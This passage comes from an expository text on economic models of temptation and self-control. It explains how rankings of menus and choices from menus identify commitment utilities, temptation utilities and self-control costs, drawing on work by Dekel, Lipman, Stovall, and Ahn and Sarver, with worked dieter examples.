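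Once the redundant states are removed, any two representations of the same ranking have the same number of positive states and the same number of negative states. The observer can pair them, positive with positive and negative with negative, so that each state in one list equals α times its partner in the other plus a constant, where α is the same for every pair but the constants can differ. The order in which the states are numbered doesn't matter, but no relabelling can turn a positive state into a negative one. Menus of lotteries therefore remove the ambiguity in the example with plain options, where one taste could have a weight of +2 or −1.

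Dekel and colleagues also connect the states to comparisons between people. If adding options makes a menu better for Beth whenever it makes the menu better for Ann, then every positive state of Ann's is also a positive state of Beth's. The same holds for negative states if Beth dislikes every addition that Ann dislikes.

### Why maxima reveal what a sum would hide

An observer who sees only how the agent ranks commitments cannot recover the components. Those rankings reveal *u*, the sum of the components, and a sum can be split in infinitely many ways. Larger menus help because each component is maximized separately over the menu, so the menu's value has a kink where a component's best option changes.

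The single-temptation dieter illustrates this. Her commitment utilities *u* are 4 for salad, 2 for fish and 1 for a burger, and her temptation utilities *v* are 0, 1.5 and 4, so her positive state, *w* = *u* + *v*, assigns them 4, 3.5 and 5. She faces a menu of two lotteries, G and L. G gives salad or a burger with equal probability, so it has *w* = 4.5 and *v* = 2. L gives a burger with probability *t* and fish otherwise, so it has *w* = 3.5 + 1.5*t* and *v* = 1.5 + 2.5*t*. The observer raises *t* from 0 to 1 and tracks the value of {G, L}.

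| Burger share *t* in L | Best by *w* | Best by *v* | Value of {G, L} | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | G | G | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1/5 to 2/3 | G | L | 3 − 2.5*t* | −2.5 |
| Above 2/3 | L | L | 2 − *t* | −1 |

At first L has no effect, because she neither takes it nor finds it the more tempting lottery. At *t* = 1/5 it becomes more tempting, and the slope falls by 2.5, the difference in *v* between a burger and fish. At *t* = 2/3 she starts to take it, and the slope rises by 1.5, the difference in *w*. A downward bend indicates a negative state, and an upward bend a positive one. The size of each bend measures that state's utility in the units of V, so all the states share one scale.

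If she had to commit to L, its value would be 2 − *t* throughout, a line with no bends and a slope of −1. Here the slope is 1.5 − 2.5, but 3 − 4 would give the same line.

More states produce more bends. Two bends may coincide for one choice of G, but another choice will separate them unless the corresponding states rank lotteries identically, in which case one of the states is redundant.

Dekel and colleagues prove uniqueness with a geometric version of this idea. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and the indifference curves of an expected utility are parallel straight lines. They take two representations that fit the same ranking, one of which contains a state that the other lacks. They draw one indifference line for every state in either representation, so that the lines form the sides of a polygon, and treat the polygon as a menu. They then remove the extra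 state's line. The polygon grows past that side only, so the extra state's maximum rises and every other state's maximum stays the same. The representation without the extra state implies that the agent is indifferent between the two polygons. Since the other representation fits the same ranking, it must imply the same indifference, so the extra state makes no difference there. Extending this to all such pairs of menus, they conclude that the state was redundant.

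### Probability and size enter as a product

If the positive states are tastes that the agent may turn out to have, as in Kreps's model, an observer cannot learn from the ranking how likely she thinks each one is. Only the product of a state's probability and its utilities enters V, whether the state is positive or negative. For example, a one-in-two chance of a taste that puts salad 4 units above fish contributes the same 2 units to every comparison as a one-in-four chance of a taste that puts salad 8 units above fish.

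Dekel and colleagues sketch one way to separate probability from size. Suppose each option is a meal together with its price, and the agent knows she will value money the same way whatever she turns out to crave. The weight a state gives to money then reveals that state's probability. They leave the axioms for such a model to later work. Another way to separate probability from size is to observe what the agent picks from menus.

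### Two accounts of cake and chips

In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel and colleagues explain the cake-and-chips dieter's ranking in two ways, using the same three utilities.

| Option | u | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the first account she will have one craving or the other, each with probability one half:

V₁(A) = ½ [ max (u + v₁) − max v₁ ] + ½ [ max (u + v₂) − max v₂ ].

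In the second account she has both cravings at once:

V₂(A) = max (u + v₁ + v₂) − max v₁ − max v₂.

All the maxima are over the options in A. Both accounts have two negative states, but the first has two positive states and the second has one.

| Menu | One craving at a time (V₁) | Both cravings at once (V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| {broccoli} | 3 | 3 |
| {broccoli, cake} | 3/2 | −1 |
| {broccoli, chips} | 3/2 | −1 |
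| {broccoli, cake, chips} | 0 | −5 |

The dieter behaves differently in the two accounts. In the first, if the menu is broccoli and cake and she craves something salty, she eats the broccoli without effort and gets 3. If she craves something sweet, she eats the cake and gets 0, so the menu is worth 3/2 on average. With both snacks available, she always gives in. In the second account, she eats the broccoli every time, but resisting one snack lowers her utility by 4 and resisting two lowers it by 8.

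Both accounts rank these four menus the same way, but they disagree about {cake, chips}. In the first account this menu is worth 0, the same as either snack alone, because she eats whichever one she craves and has nothing to resist. In the second it is worth −6, because whichever snack she eats, she has to resist the other. An observer can therefore tell the accounts apart by adding this menu to the list.

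Dekel and colleagues find this feature of the second account odd, since someone who gives in to temptation should arguably incur no self-control cost. They suggest the cost might reflect regret, though it could also come from guilt or a failed attempt to resist. A weaker form of set betweenness rules out this feature. If every option in A is at least as good a commitment as every option in B, the weaker axiom requires A ∪ B to rank between A and B. Dekel and colleagues conjectured, and the economist John Stovall proved, that given a finite additive representation, this axiom holds exactly when the agent faces one temptation at a time, as in the first account.

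### From states to a commitment utility and costs

The additive model covers many agents who are not tempted, including Kreps's agent, who only wants flexibility. Dekel and colleagues use two axioms to characterise the part of the model that describes a person who knows what she ought to choose and is uncertain only about her temptations.

The first, desire for commitment, requires every menu to contain at least one option that the agent would be at least as happy to commit to as to keep the whole menu. She may prefer to have options removed, but she never values choice for its own sake.

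The second axiom is called "approximate improvements are chosen". Suppose a dieter ranks broccoli above yogurt and yogurt above ice cream as commitments, and adding yogurt to {broccoli, ice cream} makes that menu better. The natural explanation is that she would sometimes take the yogurt. That would break her diet, so {broccoli} must be strictly better than the menu of all three. If she sometimes takes yogurt from that menu, she should also sometimes take it when broccoli is the only alternative, so {broccoli} must also be strictly better than {broccoli, yogurt}. The axiom requires this of any option that improves a menu, and of any option with improving options arbitrarily close to it, because a tie can hide an improvement.

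A ranking with a finite additive representation satisfies both axioms if and only if one can write it as

V(A) = sum over i of qᵢ × max over x in A of [ u(x) − cᵢ(x, A) ].

The *q*s are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. Each cᵢ is a self-control cost of the familiar kind, or a sum of several such costs, each with its own temptation utility. The commitment utility *u* is the same in every state.

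To get from the additive form to this one, we have to write every positive state as a mixture of *u* and the negative states:

wᵢ = aᵢu + sum over j of bᵢⱼvⱼ, plus a constant.

The weights must be nonnegative, the *a*s must sum to one, and the *b*s for each negative state must sum to one across the positive states, so that the negative state is shared out completely. Then aᵢ becomes the probability qᵢ, and (bᵢⱼ/aᵢ)vⱼ becomes a temptation utility in state i.

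Desire for commitment guarantees that such weights exist. Suppose *u* and every *v* rank *x* at least as high as *y*, but some wᵢ ranks *y* above *x*. Adding *y* to the menu {*x*} then strictly raises the maximum of wᵢ, without lowering any other positive maximum or raising any negative one. The menu {*x*, *y*} is therefore strictly better than committing to *x*, which is at least as good as committing to *y*, and this violates the axiom. So each *w* must respect any unanimous ranking by *u* and the *v*s, and by a theorem of Harsanyi's it is a weighted sum of them with no negative weights. A longer argument shows that the weights can also satisfy the adding-up conditions.

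Desire for commitment still permits a state with aᵢ = 0, but the second axiom rules it out. In such a state, the agent ignores her considered judgement and cares only about keeping self-control costs down.

The ranking of singleton menus determines *u*, but the full ranking of menus does not always determine the weights. Dekel and colleagues note that it does if *u* and the *v*s are affinely independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others plus a constant. With K outcomes, this condition can hold for at most K − 2 temptation utilities. Where it fails, the same ranking may fit different probabilities. In an example from Stovall's *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (2018), the odds of two temptations could be even or one to two.

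The axioms also exclude some people who are clearly tempted. A dieter who expects to eat frozen yogurt may prefer {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt}, because turning down the ice cream lets her feel virtuous. She prefers the larger menu to either option alone, which violates desire for commitment, as Dekel and colleagues concede.

### When the commitment utility is itself uncertain

Dekel and colleagues let the temptations vary from state to state but keep *u* fixed, so the agent always knows what is best for her. Real people are often unsure about that too, but the model leaves this out because, if *u* also varied, we could learn very little about either *u* or the temptations from the ranking of menus.

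We can turn any additive representation into a version with an uncertain commitment utility. We assign each negative state to any one of the positive states, then define uᵢ as positive state i minus the negative states assigned to it. The formula then has the form of a temptation model in which the agent's judgement is uᵢ in state i. The ranking gives no basis for choosing one assignment over another.

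The first account of cake and chips shows how much the results can differ. Its positive states are ½(*u* + v₁) and ½(*u* + v₂), and its negative states are ½v₁ and ½v₂. If we pair each positive state with the negative state that has the same v, the agent's judgement is *u* in both cases and she always thinks broccoli is best. If we swap the negative states and again treat the two cases as equally likely, we get the following utilities.

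| Option | Judgement, case 1 | Temptation, case 1 | Judgement, case 2 | Temptation, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cake | −6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Chips | 6 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

This agent never thinks broccoli is best. Half the time (case 1) she judges that she should eat chips but is tempted by cake, and the other half (case 2) the two are reversed. Yet she values every menu, including menus of lotteries, exactly as the woman who always wants broccoli does. For example, {broccoli, cake} is worth 5 − 6 = −1 in case 1 and 6 − 2 = 4 in case 2, so its average value is 3/2, as before.

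Since the construction works for any additive representation, an uncertain commitment utility adds no testable restriction to the additive model. Stovall shows that this remains true even if each state may have only one temptation, because one can split every positive and every negative state into pieces, in arbitrary shares, and pair the pieces off. Even if a utility appears among the uᵢ in one version, an observer could not conclude that the agent might ever judge by it, because another version would leave it out.

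### Choosing among sets of menus

Stovall's solution is to add a date before the agent chooses a menu and observe her choice of a set of menus, which he calls a neighbourhood. She then learns what she judges best and what will tempt her, and picks a menu from the neighbourhood. She is tempted only at the last date, when she picks an option from that menu.

His example is the financial advice to freeze your credit card in a block of ice. Let ℓ be low spending and *h* high spending. Someone who cuts up the card has the neighbourhood {{ℓ}}. Someone who carries it has {{ℓ, *h*}}, and must decide in the shop. A frozen card takes hours to thaw, so its owner must decide before she is in the shop, and her neighbourhood is {{ℓ}, {ℓ, *h*}}. A person who freezes the card reveals that she wants to keep the option of spending in case she needs it, and to decide before she is tempted.

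Two axioms generalise these motives. Adding menus to a neighbourhood never makes it worse. And being able to choose between menus A and B in the middle period is at least as good as having only the combined menu A ∪ B, whatever other menus are available. With a further consistency axiom that limits each state to one temptation, and with the basic axioms adapted to neighbourhoods, the value of a neighbourhood X is

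V(X) = sum over i of max over A in X of { max over x in A of [ uᵢ(x) + vᵢ(x) ] − max over x in A of vᵢ(x) }.

After the observer removes redundant states, every uᵢ and vᵢ in this formula is unique up to a common multiplier, added constants and the numbering of the states. The reason is the same as for menus, but applied to sets of menus. The agent now picks the best menu in each state, so that state's judgement and temptation appear in the same maximum, and the observer can no longer swap temptations between states.

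We can see this by offering each of the two broccoli agents the neighbourhood {{broccoli}, {cake}, {chips}}, which lets her commit to any dish after she learns her state but before she is tempted. The agent who always judges broccoli best commits to it and gets 3, the same as from {{broccoli}}. The other agent commits to chips in case 1 and to cake in case 2, and gets 6. So only the second would give anything up for the chance to wait. Stovall describes a realistic agent of this second type, who is waiting for a study on whether low-fat or high-protein diets are healthier. She expects that once she knows whether to eat pasta or steak, the other dish will tempt her.

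Even here, if *u* varies across states, the probability of a state and the size of its utilities enter as a product. Stovall can separate them when *u* is the same in every state, because *u* then provides a common unit. The observer can check this condition. If committing to *x* is at least as good as committing to *y*, being able to choose between the two commitments later must add no value. If the condition holds and *u* is not constant, rankings of neighbourhoods determine the probabilities, including those in the example where menus allowed either even odds or odds of one to two.

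These results depend on the agent learning what tempts her before she picks a menu. Stovall notes that if she learned it only afterwards, the ranking of neighbourhoods would leave ambiguities similar to those left by the ranking of menus. Likewise, the frozen card helps the observer only if, before it thaws, its owner knows what she will be tempted to buy.

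## Rival accounts of temptation that rank menus identically

The dieter with one temptation utility values {salad, fish} at 2.5, between salad alone (4) and fish alone (2). In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she eats the salad, and the missing 1.5 is the cost of resisting the fish. But someone who never resists temptation, and doesn't know how strongly the fish will tempt her, could also value the menu at 2.5. Dekel and Lipman (2012) show in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* that for every agent with Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control costs, there is an agent without such costs who ranks all menus, including menus of lotteries, identically.

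### Two models with uncertain temptation

Dekel and Lipman compare two models. In both, the commitment utility *u* is fixed and the agent is unsure what will tempt her.

In the random Strotz model, chance picks the later self's utility *w* from a known probability distribution. The later self takes whatever is best by *w* and, as before, breaks ties in favour of *u*. A menu is worth the average commitment utility of what she will take:

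V(A) = average over w of [ u(the option in A that is best by w) ].

In the random Gul–Pesendorfer model, chance picks a temptation utility *v*, and the agent then behaves as in the basic self-control model:

V(A) = average over v of [ max over x in A of (u(x) + v(x)) − max over x in A of v(x) ].

The original Strotz model is the case with only one possible *w*, and Gul and Pesendorfer's is the case with only one possible *v*. Dekel and Lipman find uncertainty about temptation plausible in itself. This uncertainty can also smooth the jumps in a Strotz agent's valuation of menus, because a later self whose tastes vary smoothly is almost never indifferent between two options.

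### From a cost of resisting to a chance of giving in

For any agent with self-control, with utilities *u* and *v*, Dekel and Lipman construct a double who has the same *u* but never resists temptation. The double's later utility is *v* + *ru*, where *r* is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. She follows temptation alone when *r* = 0 and maximises *u* + *v* when *r* = 1, as the agent with self-control does. Dekel and Lipman call *v* the direction of the temptation and use *r* to measure its intensity, with a higher *r* meaning a milder temptation.

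To see why the two agents value every menu equally, fix a menu A and define

U(r) = max over x in A of [ v(x) + r u(x) ].

Each option gives a straight line in *r*, whose slope is the option's commitment utility. U follows the highest of these lines, so its slope at any *r* is the commitment utility of what the double takes when she draws that *r*. Since *r* is uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope is the double's value for the menu. The average slope over an interval of length one is also the total rise, which is

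U(1) − U(0) = max (u + v) − max v.

This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. Auction theorists use the same argument, where *r* is a bidder's valuation of the good and the slope is her probability of winning it.

For {salad, fish}, salad has *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, and fish has *u* = 2 and *v* = 1.5. The lines are 4*r* and 1.5 + 2*r*, which cross at *r* = 3/4. U starts at 1.5, climbs at rate 2 until it reaches 3, and then climbs at rate 4 until it reaches 4, a total rise of 2.5. The double eats fish when *r* is below 3/4 and salad when it is above, so she eats salad a quarter of the time. Her average commitment utility is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5.

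The distribution of *r* is the same for every menu, so both agents rank all menus identically. For the menu {salad, burger}, the burger maximizes *v* + *ru* for every *r* up to 1, so both agents always eat the burger and value the menu at 1.

The match also holds when the observer measures *v* by replacing the fish with a lottery of 80% fish and 20% burger, which lowers the menu's value to 2. The double now eats salad only if *r* is above 10/11, so she gets a commitment utility of 4 one time in eleven and 1.8 otherwise, which also averages 2.

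For an agent in the random Gul–Pesendorfer model, we can apply the same construction to each possible *v* and then average. Any ranking with a random Gul–Pesendorfer representation therefore also has a random Strotz representation (Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 1).

Economists had already recast self-control costs as a struggle between selves. Dekel and Lipman mention a 2007 paper by Chatterjee and Krishna in which a tempted self decides with some probability and an untempted self decides otherwise. That probability has to depend on the menu. For our dieter, it would be 3/4 at {salad, fish} and 1 at {salad, burger}. Dekel and Lipman think this dependence is hard to interpret in general, and their own construction needs only one distribution for all menus.

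### Infinitely many self-control models for one ranking

The same formula shows that even an observer who is sure that resisting is costly can't recover the distribution of temptations. We can split the rise of U at *r* = 1/2:

U(1/2) − U(0) = max (v + ½u) − max v = ½ [ max (u + 2v) − max 2v ],

U(1) − U(1/2) = max (v + u) − max (v + ½u) = ½ [ max (2u + 2v) − max (2v + u) ].

Each bracket is a Gul–Pesendorfer value. The temptation utility is 2*v* in the upper line and 2*v* + *u* in the lower one. An agent who faces each of these temptations half the time therefore ranks menus exactly as the original dieter does.

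When her temptation utility is 2*v*, fish has a temptation utility of 3 and salad 0. Adding *u* gives 5 for fish and 4 for salad, so she eats the fish, uses no self-control and gets 2. When her temptation utility is 2*v* + *u*, fish has a temptation utility of 5 and salad 4. Adding *u* gives 7 for fish and 8 for salad, so she eats the salad at a self-control cost of 1 and gets 3. The menu is again worth 2.5 on average.

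| Account of {salad, fish} | How often she eats salad | Average *u* of what she eats | Average self-control cost | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control, temptation *v* | Always | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Self-control, temptation 2*v* or 2*v* + *u* | Half the time | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Random Strotz, later utility *v* + *ru* | A quarter of the time | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

This is consistent with the uniqueness of the non-redundant states in the additive model, because the utility *v* + ½*u* enters the half-and-half account twice, once as a positive state and once as a negative one. The two terms cancel for every menu, leaving *u* + *v* as the only positive state and *v* as the only negative one, as in the original account. The menu ranking determines those two states but cannot be used to tell whether an account includes the third.

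The cancelled state still affects what she eats. In the half of cases where her temptation utility is 2*v*, she maximises *u* + 2*v*, which ranks options as *v* + ½*u* does. An observer who removes redundant states from the formula therefore loses a prediction about what she eats. The example is consistent with the result of Dekel and colleagues, who could recover the probabilities of temptations from a ranking if *u* and the temptation utilities were affinely independent. Here they are not, since *u* + 2*v* is the sum of the other two temptation utilities.

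There is nothing special about cutting at one half. If we cut the interval at any points 0 = d₀ < d₁ < … < d_N = 1, the piece from dₙ₋₁ to dₙ corresponds to the temptation utility

vₙ = (v + dₙ₋₁u) / (dₙ − dₙ₋₁),

which strikes with probability dₙ − dₙ₋₁. When it does, the agent chooses by *v* + dₙ*u*. Each set of cuts gives a different self-control model, and all of them fit the same ranking.

With one cut at a point *c* below 3/4, the dieter eats salad with probability 1 − *c*, so the ranking is compatible with any frequency of salad above one quarter. No self-control model with this ranking allows a frequency below one quarter, because the menu's value is the average *u* of what she eats minus any self-control costs, which means that average must be at least 2.5.

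Finer cuts bring her behaviour closer to that of the double who never resists. With ten equal pieces, she eats salad three times in ten, at an average self-control cost of 0.1. With N equal pieces, the temptation utilities are N*v* + (n − 1)*u*, which grow without limit as N increases. Dekel and Lipman note that the sequence of models therefore does not converge to any random Gul–Pesendorfer model, even though the choices converge to those of the random Strotz agent.

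### When an agent who never resists has a double with self-control

Only some random Strotz agents can also be described by the random Gul–Pesendorfer model. A Strotz agent with a single, known temptation has jumps in her valuation of menus, and no agent in the random Gul–Pesendorfer model does. Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 2 states that a random Strotz ranking has a random Gul–Pesendorfer representation exactly when it has a random Strotz representation in which, for each direction *v*, the distribution of the intensity of temptation *r* has a lower semicontinuous density. This condition is weak. A Riemann integrable density, for example, is enough.

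The proof starts with an agent whose *r* is uniform between two numbers *a* and *b*. The same change of variables as before turns this agent into a self-control agent with temptation utility (*v* + *au*)/(*b* − *a*). For other densities, Dekel and Lipman slice the area under the density curve horizontally, so that each thin slice is a uniform distribution over one or more intervals. The agent is then a mixture of self-control agents, one for each interval.

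Suppose, for example, that the density of *r* is 1.5 below ½ and 0.5 above it. This is an even mixture of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0, ½]. The matching self-control agent has temptation utility *v* half the time and 2*v* otherwise. Both agents value {salad, fish} at 2.25, but the agent who never resists eats salad one time in eight, while the one with self-control eats it half the time.

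If a ranking of menus contains a jump, it is therefore evidence against self-control costs of Gul and Pesendorfer's kind, but no ranking can establish that such costs exist. Even the evidence against them is hard to obtain, because with finitely many observations a jump looks the same as a steep slope. The result also affects how we read Stovall's earlier axioms for agents who face one of finitely many temptations, each costly to resist, because those axioms describe equally well a class of agents who never resist anything.

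A ranking can still show that temptation is uncertain. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an agent who never resists temptation and is equally likely to have either of two later tastes. She thinks two healthy dishes, h₁ and h₂, are equally good and two desserts, d₁ and d₂, are equally bad. One taste ranks them h₁, d₂, h₂, d₁ and the other h₂, d₁, h₁, d₂.

With either {h₁, d₁} or {h₂, d₂}, she has a healthy meal half the time. With all four options, she picks a healthy dish under either taste, so the combined menu is better than either part. This violates set betweenness, so no model with a single fixed temptation fits. If the intensity of each taste also varied smoothly, the observer would know that temptation was random but not whether resisting it made her worse off.

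The ambiguity remains even when self-control costs depend on the most tempting option on the menu, as in one version of Noor and Takeoka's model. Dekel and Lipman show that an agent who never resists temptation can rank menus identically, with *r* uniform between 0 and an upper limit that falls as the menu becomes more tempting. She is therefore more likely to give in when choosing from menus where the self-control agent finds it harder to resist.

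### What the ranking determines if the agent never resists

Within the random Strotz family, the ranking determines the representation almost uniquely. By Theorem 3, if two random Strotz representations fit the same ranking, their commitment utilities are equal up to a positive multiplier and a constant, and their distributions of later utilities are ordinally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probability to every set of later preferences. The later self's utility matters in this model only through what she picks, so *w* and 2*w* count as one preference because they always lead to the same choice.

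If *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*), the menu {*x*, *y*} is worth *p* *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*y*), where *p* is the chance that the later self picks *x*. An observer who knows *u* can therefore work out *p* from the agent's ranking of menus. For {salad, fish}, *p* is 1/4, and when the 80–20 lottery replaces the fish, *p* is 1/11.

To recover the whole distribution, Dekel and Lipman use much larger menus. For each direction of temptation, the menu contains one option that a later self tempted in that direction likes very much, and a second that is slightly better according to *u*. The later self takes the second option only if her taste is close enough to *u*. The first options all have the same commitment utility, which we can set to zero. Dividing the menu's value by the size of the slight improvement then gives, in the limit, the probability that the later taste is at least that close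 to *u*. The menus don't depend on which representation we start from, so any two representations that fit the ranking must agree on all these probabilities, which determine the rest of the distribution.

Because the distribution is unique, Dekel and Lipman can use it to compare agents. They call one agent more temptation averse than another if the two rank singleton menus the same way and the first wants to commit to an option on a menu whenever the second does. If both agents' *u* is on the same scale, this means the first values every menu no higher than the second does. Theorem 4 says that, for random Strotz agents, this holds exactly when we can describe the two as facing the same directions of temptation with the same probabilities, with the more averse agent's *r* tending to be lower in every direction. That is, the other agent's distribution of *r* first-order stochastically dominates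 hers in each direction. For example, a dieter whose *r* is uniform between 0 and ½ always eats the fish and values {salad, fish} at 2. She is more temptation averse than one whose *r* is uniform between 0 and 1.

Uniqueness of this kind is not evidence that the agent never resists temptation. An observer who assumes the random Strotz model will infer one distribution of later tastes from the original dieter's ranking and use it to predict that she eats fish three times in four, but if she is actually Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter, she never eats fish.

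### How choices from menus separate the two families

Dekel and Lipman therefore recommend observing what the agent chooses from the menu as well as how she ranks menus. This requires the additional assumption that she chooses as she anticipated.

Their Theorem 5 considers a random Strotz agent and a random Gul–Pesendorfer agent who make the same, possibly random, choices from menus. If the two also rank singleton menus the same way, the Gul–Pesendorfer agent is more temptation averse. She is strictly more so if anything ever tempts her, in which case the two agents can't rank all menus the same way.

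The random Strotz agent values a menu at the average commitment utility of what she takes from it. The agent with self-control values it at the same average minus her self-control costs. Suppose both eat salad from {salad, fish} half the time. The random Strotz agent, who never resists temptation, values the menu at 3, while the agent with self-control, who faces the temptations 2*v* and 2*v* + *u*, values it at 2.5.

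Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey gives the matching result that, for a fixed ranking of menus, the agent who never resists must behave worse by the standard of *u*. She can value the menu less than salad alone only because she sometimes eats something else, so she must give in more often to account for the same loss.

A direct test follows from the theorem. The observer records the frequency *p* with which the dieter eats salad from {salad, fish}, then asks her to compare that menu with a commitment to a lottery that yields salad with probability *p* and fish otherwise. A random Strotz agent is indifferent, while an agent who bears self-control costs at this menu prefers the lottery. The difference in utility, 2 + 2*p* − 2.5, is her average self-control cost. The test requires a menu at which she sometimes resists temptation. The menu {salad, burger} would not work because in both accounts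 she always eats the burger and bears no cost.

Choices from menus would not be enough on their own, because both models predict that the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with random tastes. Dekel and Lipman also note that such choices reveal nothing about *u* if the agent has self-control, since she maximises *u* + *v*. For any other commitment utility *û*, the temptation utility *u* + *v* − *û* gives the same sum and hence the same choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* also combines the two kinds of data. The ranking of menus does not in general separate an agent's private information from the intensity of scrutiny she faces, but the ranking and her choices from menus together do.

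### When v measures a real cost

In both accounts of the dieter, salad is the better commitment, fish tempts her, and having fish on the menu lowers the menu's value by 1.5. The source of that loss differs. If she has self-control, it comes from the disutility of resisting fish while she eats the salad, which *v*(fish) − *v*(salad) measures. If she never resists, it comes from a three-in-four chance of losing 2, and *v* describes only the direction in which her later tastes may lean.

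Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, uses a model that allows for both. The agent thinks she will resist with probability *p*, at a cost *m*, and will otherwise give in. Being able to commit to salad is then worth

p × m + (1 − p) × [u(salad) − u(fish)].

For our dieter this equals 1.5 and the gap in *u* is 2, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *p* and *m*. The three accounts in the table all satisfy it, with *p* = 1 and *m* = 1.5; *p* = ½ and *m* = 1; and *p* = ¼ and *m* = 0.

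The difference matters for policy. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. If resisting temptation takes effort, the ban can help former smokers who would not have relapsed, by sparing them that effort. An estimate based only on how many people the ban stops from smoking would miss this benefit. If people want commitment only because they might give in, the ban does nothing for someone who was certain to abstain.

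Lipman and Pesendorfer state assumptions that would justify reading *v* as a cost. They assume that a single, stable preference governs the agent's choices from menus, so she does not switch between salad and fish for no visible reason. They also adopt an axiom called sophistication, under which the agent will choose an added option over everything already on the menu if adding it improves the menu. Adding salad to {fish} improves the menu, so she must always choose the salad. Fish can then lower the menu's value only by making the salad less pleasant to choose. Under these assumptions and the usual axioms, an agent who sometimes benefits from extra options either has self-control costs or is a Strotz agent with one known temptation. The Strotz agent never ranks {salad, fish} strictly between {salad} and {fish}.

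Assuming a stable preference excludes the random Strotz agent, and an observer can check that assumption by watching repeated lunches. The assumption of sophistication is harder to drop. Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss Igor Kopylov's model of self-deception, which adds a term, κ max *u*, to the value of a menu for the virtuous choice the agent likes to think she might make. Suppose a dieter's temptation utility is 2*v* and κ is 1/3. On a scale where salad alone is worth 4 and fish alone 2, she values {salad, fish} at 2.5, but she eats the fish every time.

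In the lottery test, this dieter would prefer the menu to committing to what she actually eats, which neither of Dekel and Lipman's models allows. An agent who is too optimistic and also has self-control costs is a harder case, because the two effects can offset each other and make her look like a random Strotz agent. The test therefore measures self-control costs only if the agent predicts her own behaviour correctly.

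An observer can test which account holds by asking the agent what she expects to choose. Toussaert does this, since only someone who fears giving in should expect to do so with positive probability. The accounts also differ in what determines how much she would pay to have the temptation removed. If she never resists, the amount is her perceived chance of giving in multiplied by the loss in *u*. If she is sure to resist, it is the gap in *v*, so it should rise with how enticing she finds the option even though she expects never to take it. Roy-Chowdhury looks for evidence of the effort of resisting by measuring how long people deliberate before turning a temptation down.

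## Combining choices of menus with choices from them

An agent's ranking of menus depends on what she expects to do at noon, while her choices from menus show what she does. Neither kind of data determines everything, but each can often determine what the other doesn't.

### What choices from menus determine

As Dekel and Lipman noted, the lunch choices of Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter reveal only the sum *u* + *v*, so any commitment utility *û* fits them if the temptation utility is *v̂* = *u* + *v* − *û*. For example, the same choices fit a burger lover or a diner who feels no temptation.

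| Option | u + v | Actual u, v | Burger lover's û, v̂ | Untempted û, v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Fish | 3.5 | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 | 3.5, 0 |
| Burger | 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 5, 0 |

The burger lover would commit to a burger but is tempted by salad. The untempted diner has no such conflict. Both make the same choices as the dieter from every menu of dishes or lotteries.

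Random temptation doesn't help, because if the agent may face any of several temptation utilities, the observer can adjust each one in the same way and keep its probability. A random Strotz agent whose temptation varies smoothly poses a similar problem, because her *u* affects her choices only when it breaks ties, and ties almost never occur.

The observer could also ask the dieter to rank singleton menus, which gives *u*. This still doesn't give *v*, because her choices from menus determine *u* + *v* only up to a positive scale factor. With *u* fixed at 4, 2 and 1, her temptation utility could be *k*(*u* + *v*) − *u* for any positive *k*. Resisting the fish lowers her utility by 1.5 if *k* is 1, and by 1 if *k* is 2. One more comparison distinguishes these cases, since {salad, fish} is worth 2.5 to her in the first and 3 in the second.

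A full ranking of menus would have given us both utilities without observing any lunches, but only if we assume that the dieter has self-control costs and predicts her own choices correctly. Observing her lunches as well as her ranking lets us question both assumptions. Dekel and Lipman showed that it can also separate random Strotz agents from agents with random self-control costs.

### Separating probability from magnitude

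Choices of menus and choices from them complement each other best for Kreps's agent, who wants flexibility because she doesn't know her future tastes. Her ranking of menus reveals only the product of each taste's probability and its utilities, but her choices from menus can separate the two.

Suppose a diner will sometimes want salad and sometimes steak. In each mood, we assign zero utility to the dish she doesn't want.

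| Account | Chance of salad mood | Gap in salad's favour | Chance of steak mood | Gap in steak's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wants salad | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usually wants steak | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In both accounts, salad alone is worth 0.8, steak alone 0.4, and the menu with both 1.2, so an observer can't distinguish the accounts by how she ranks menus. But when she orders from {salad, steak}, she picks salad 80% of the time in one account and 20% in the other.

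Choice frequencies have the opposite limitation. They determine the probability of each taste but not its strength, because multiplying the utilities in one mood by ten doesn't change what she orders. An observer who knew only that she orders salad 80% of the time couldn't tell whether replacing salad on the menu with another dish would make her better or worse off on average.

In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine choices of menus with choices from them. They assume finitely many tastes and connect the stages with two axioms.

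- If adding an option improves a menu, the agent must sometimes choose that option from the enlarged menu.
- If she sometimes chooses an added option, and would still sometimes choose it after any small enough change to it and to the rest of the menu, then adding it must improve the menu.

The clause about small changes deals with ties. Someone who flips a coin between two identical salads chooses each half the time, but loses nothing if the restaurant removes one of them.

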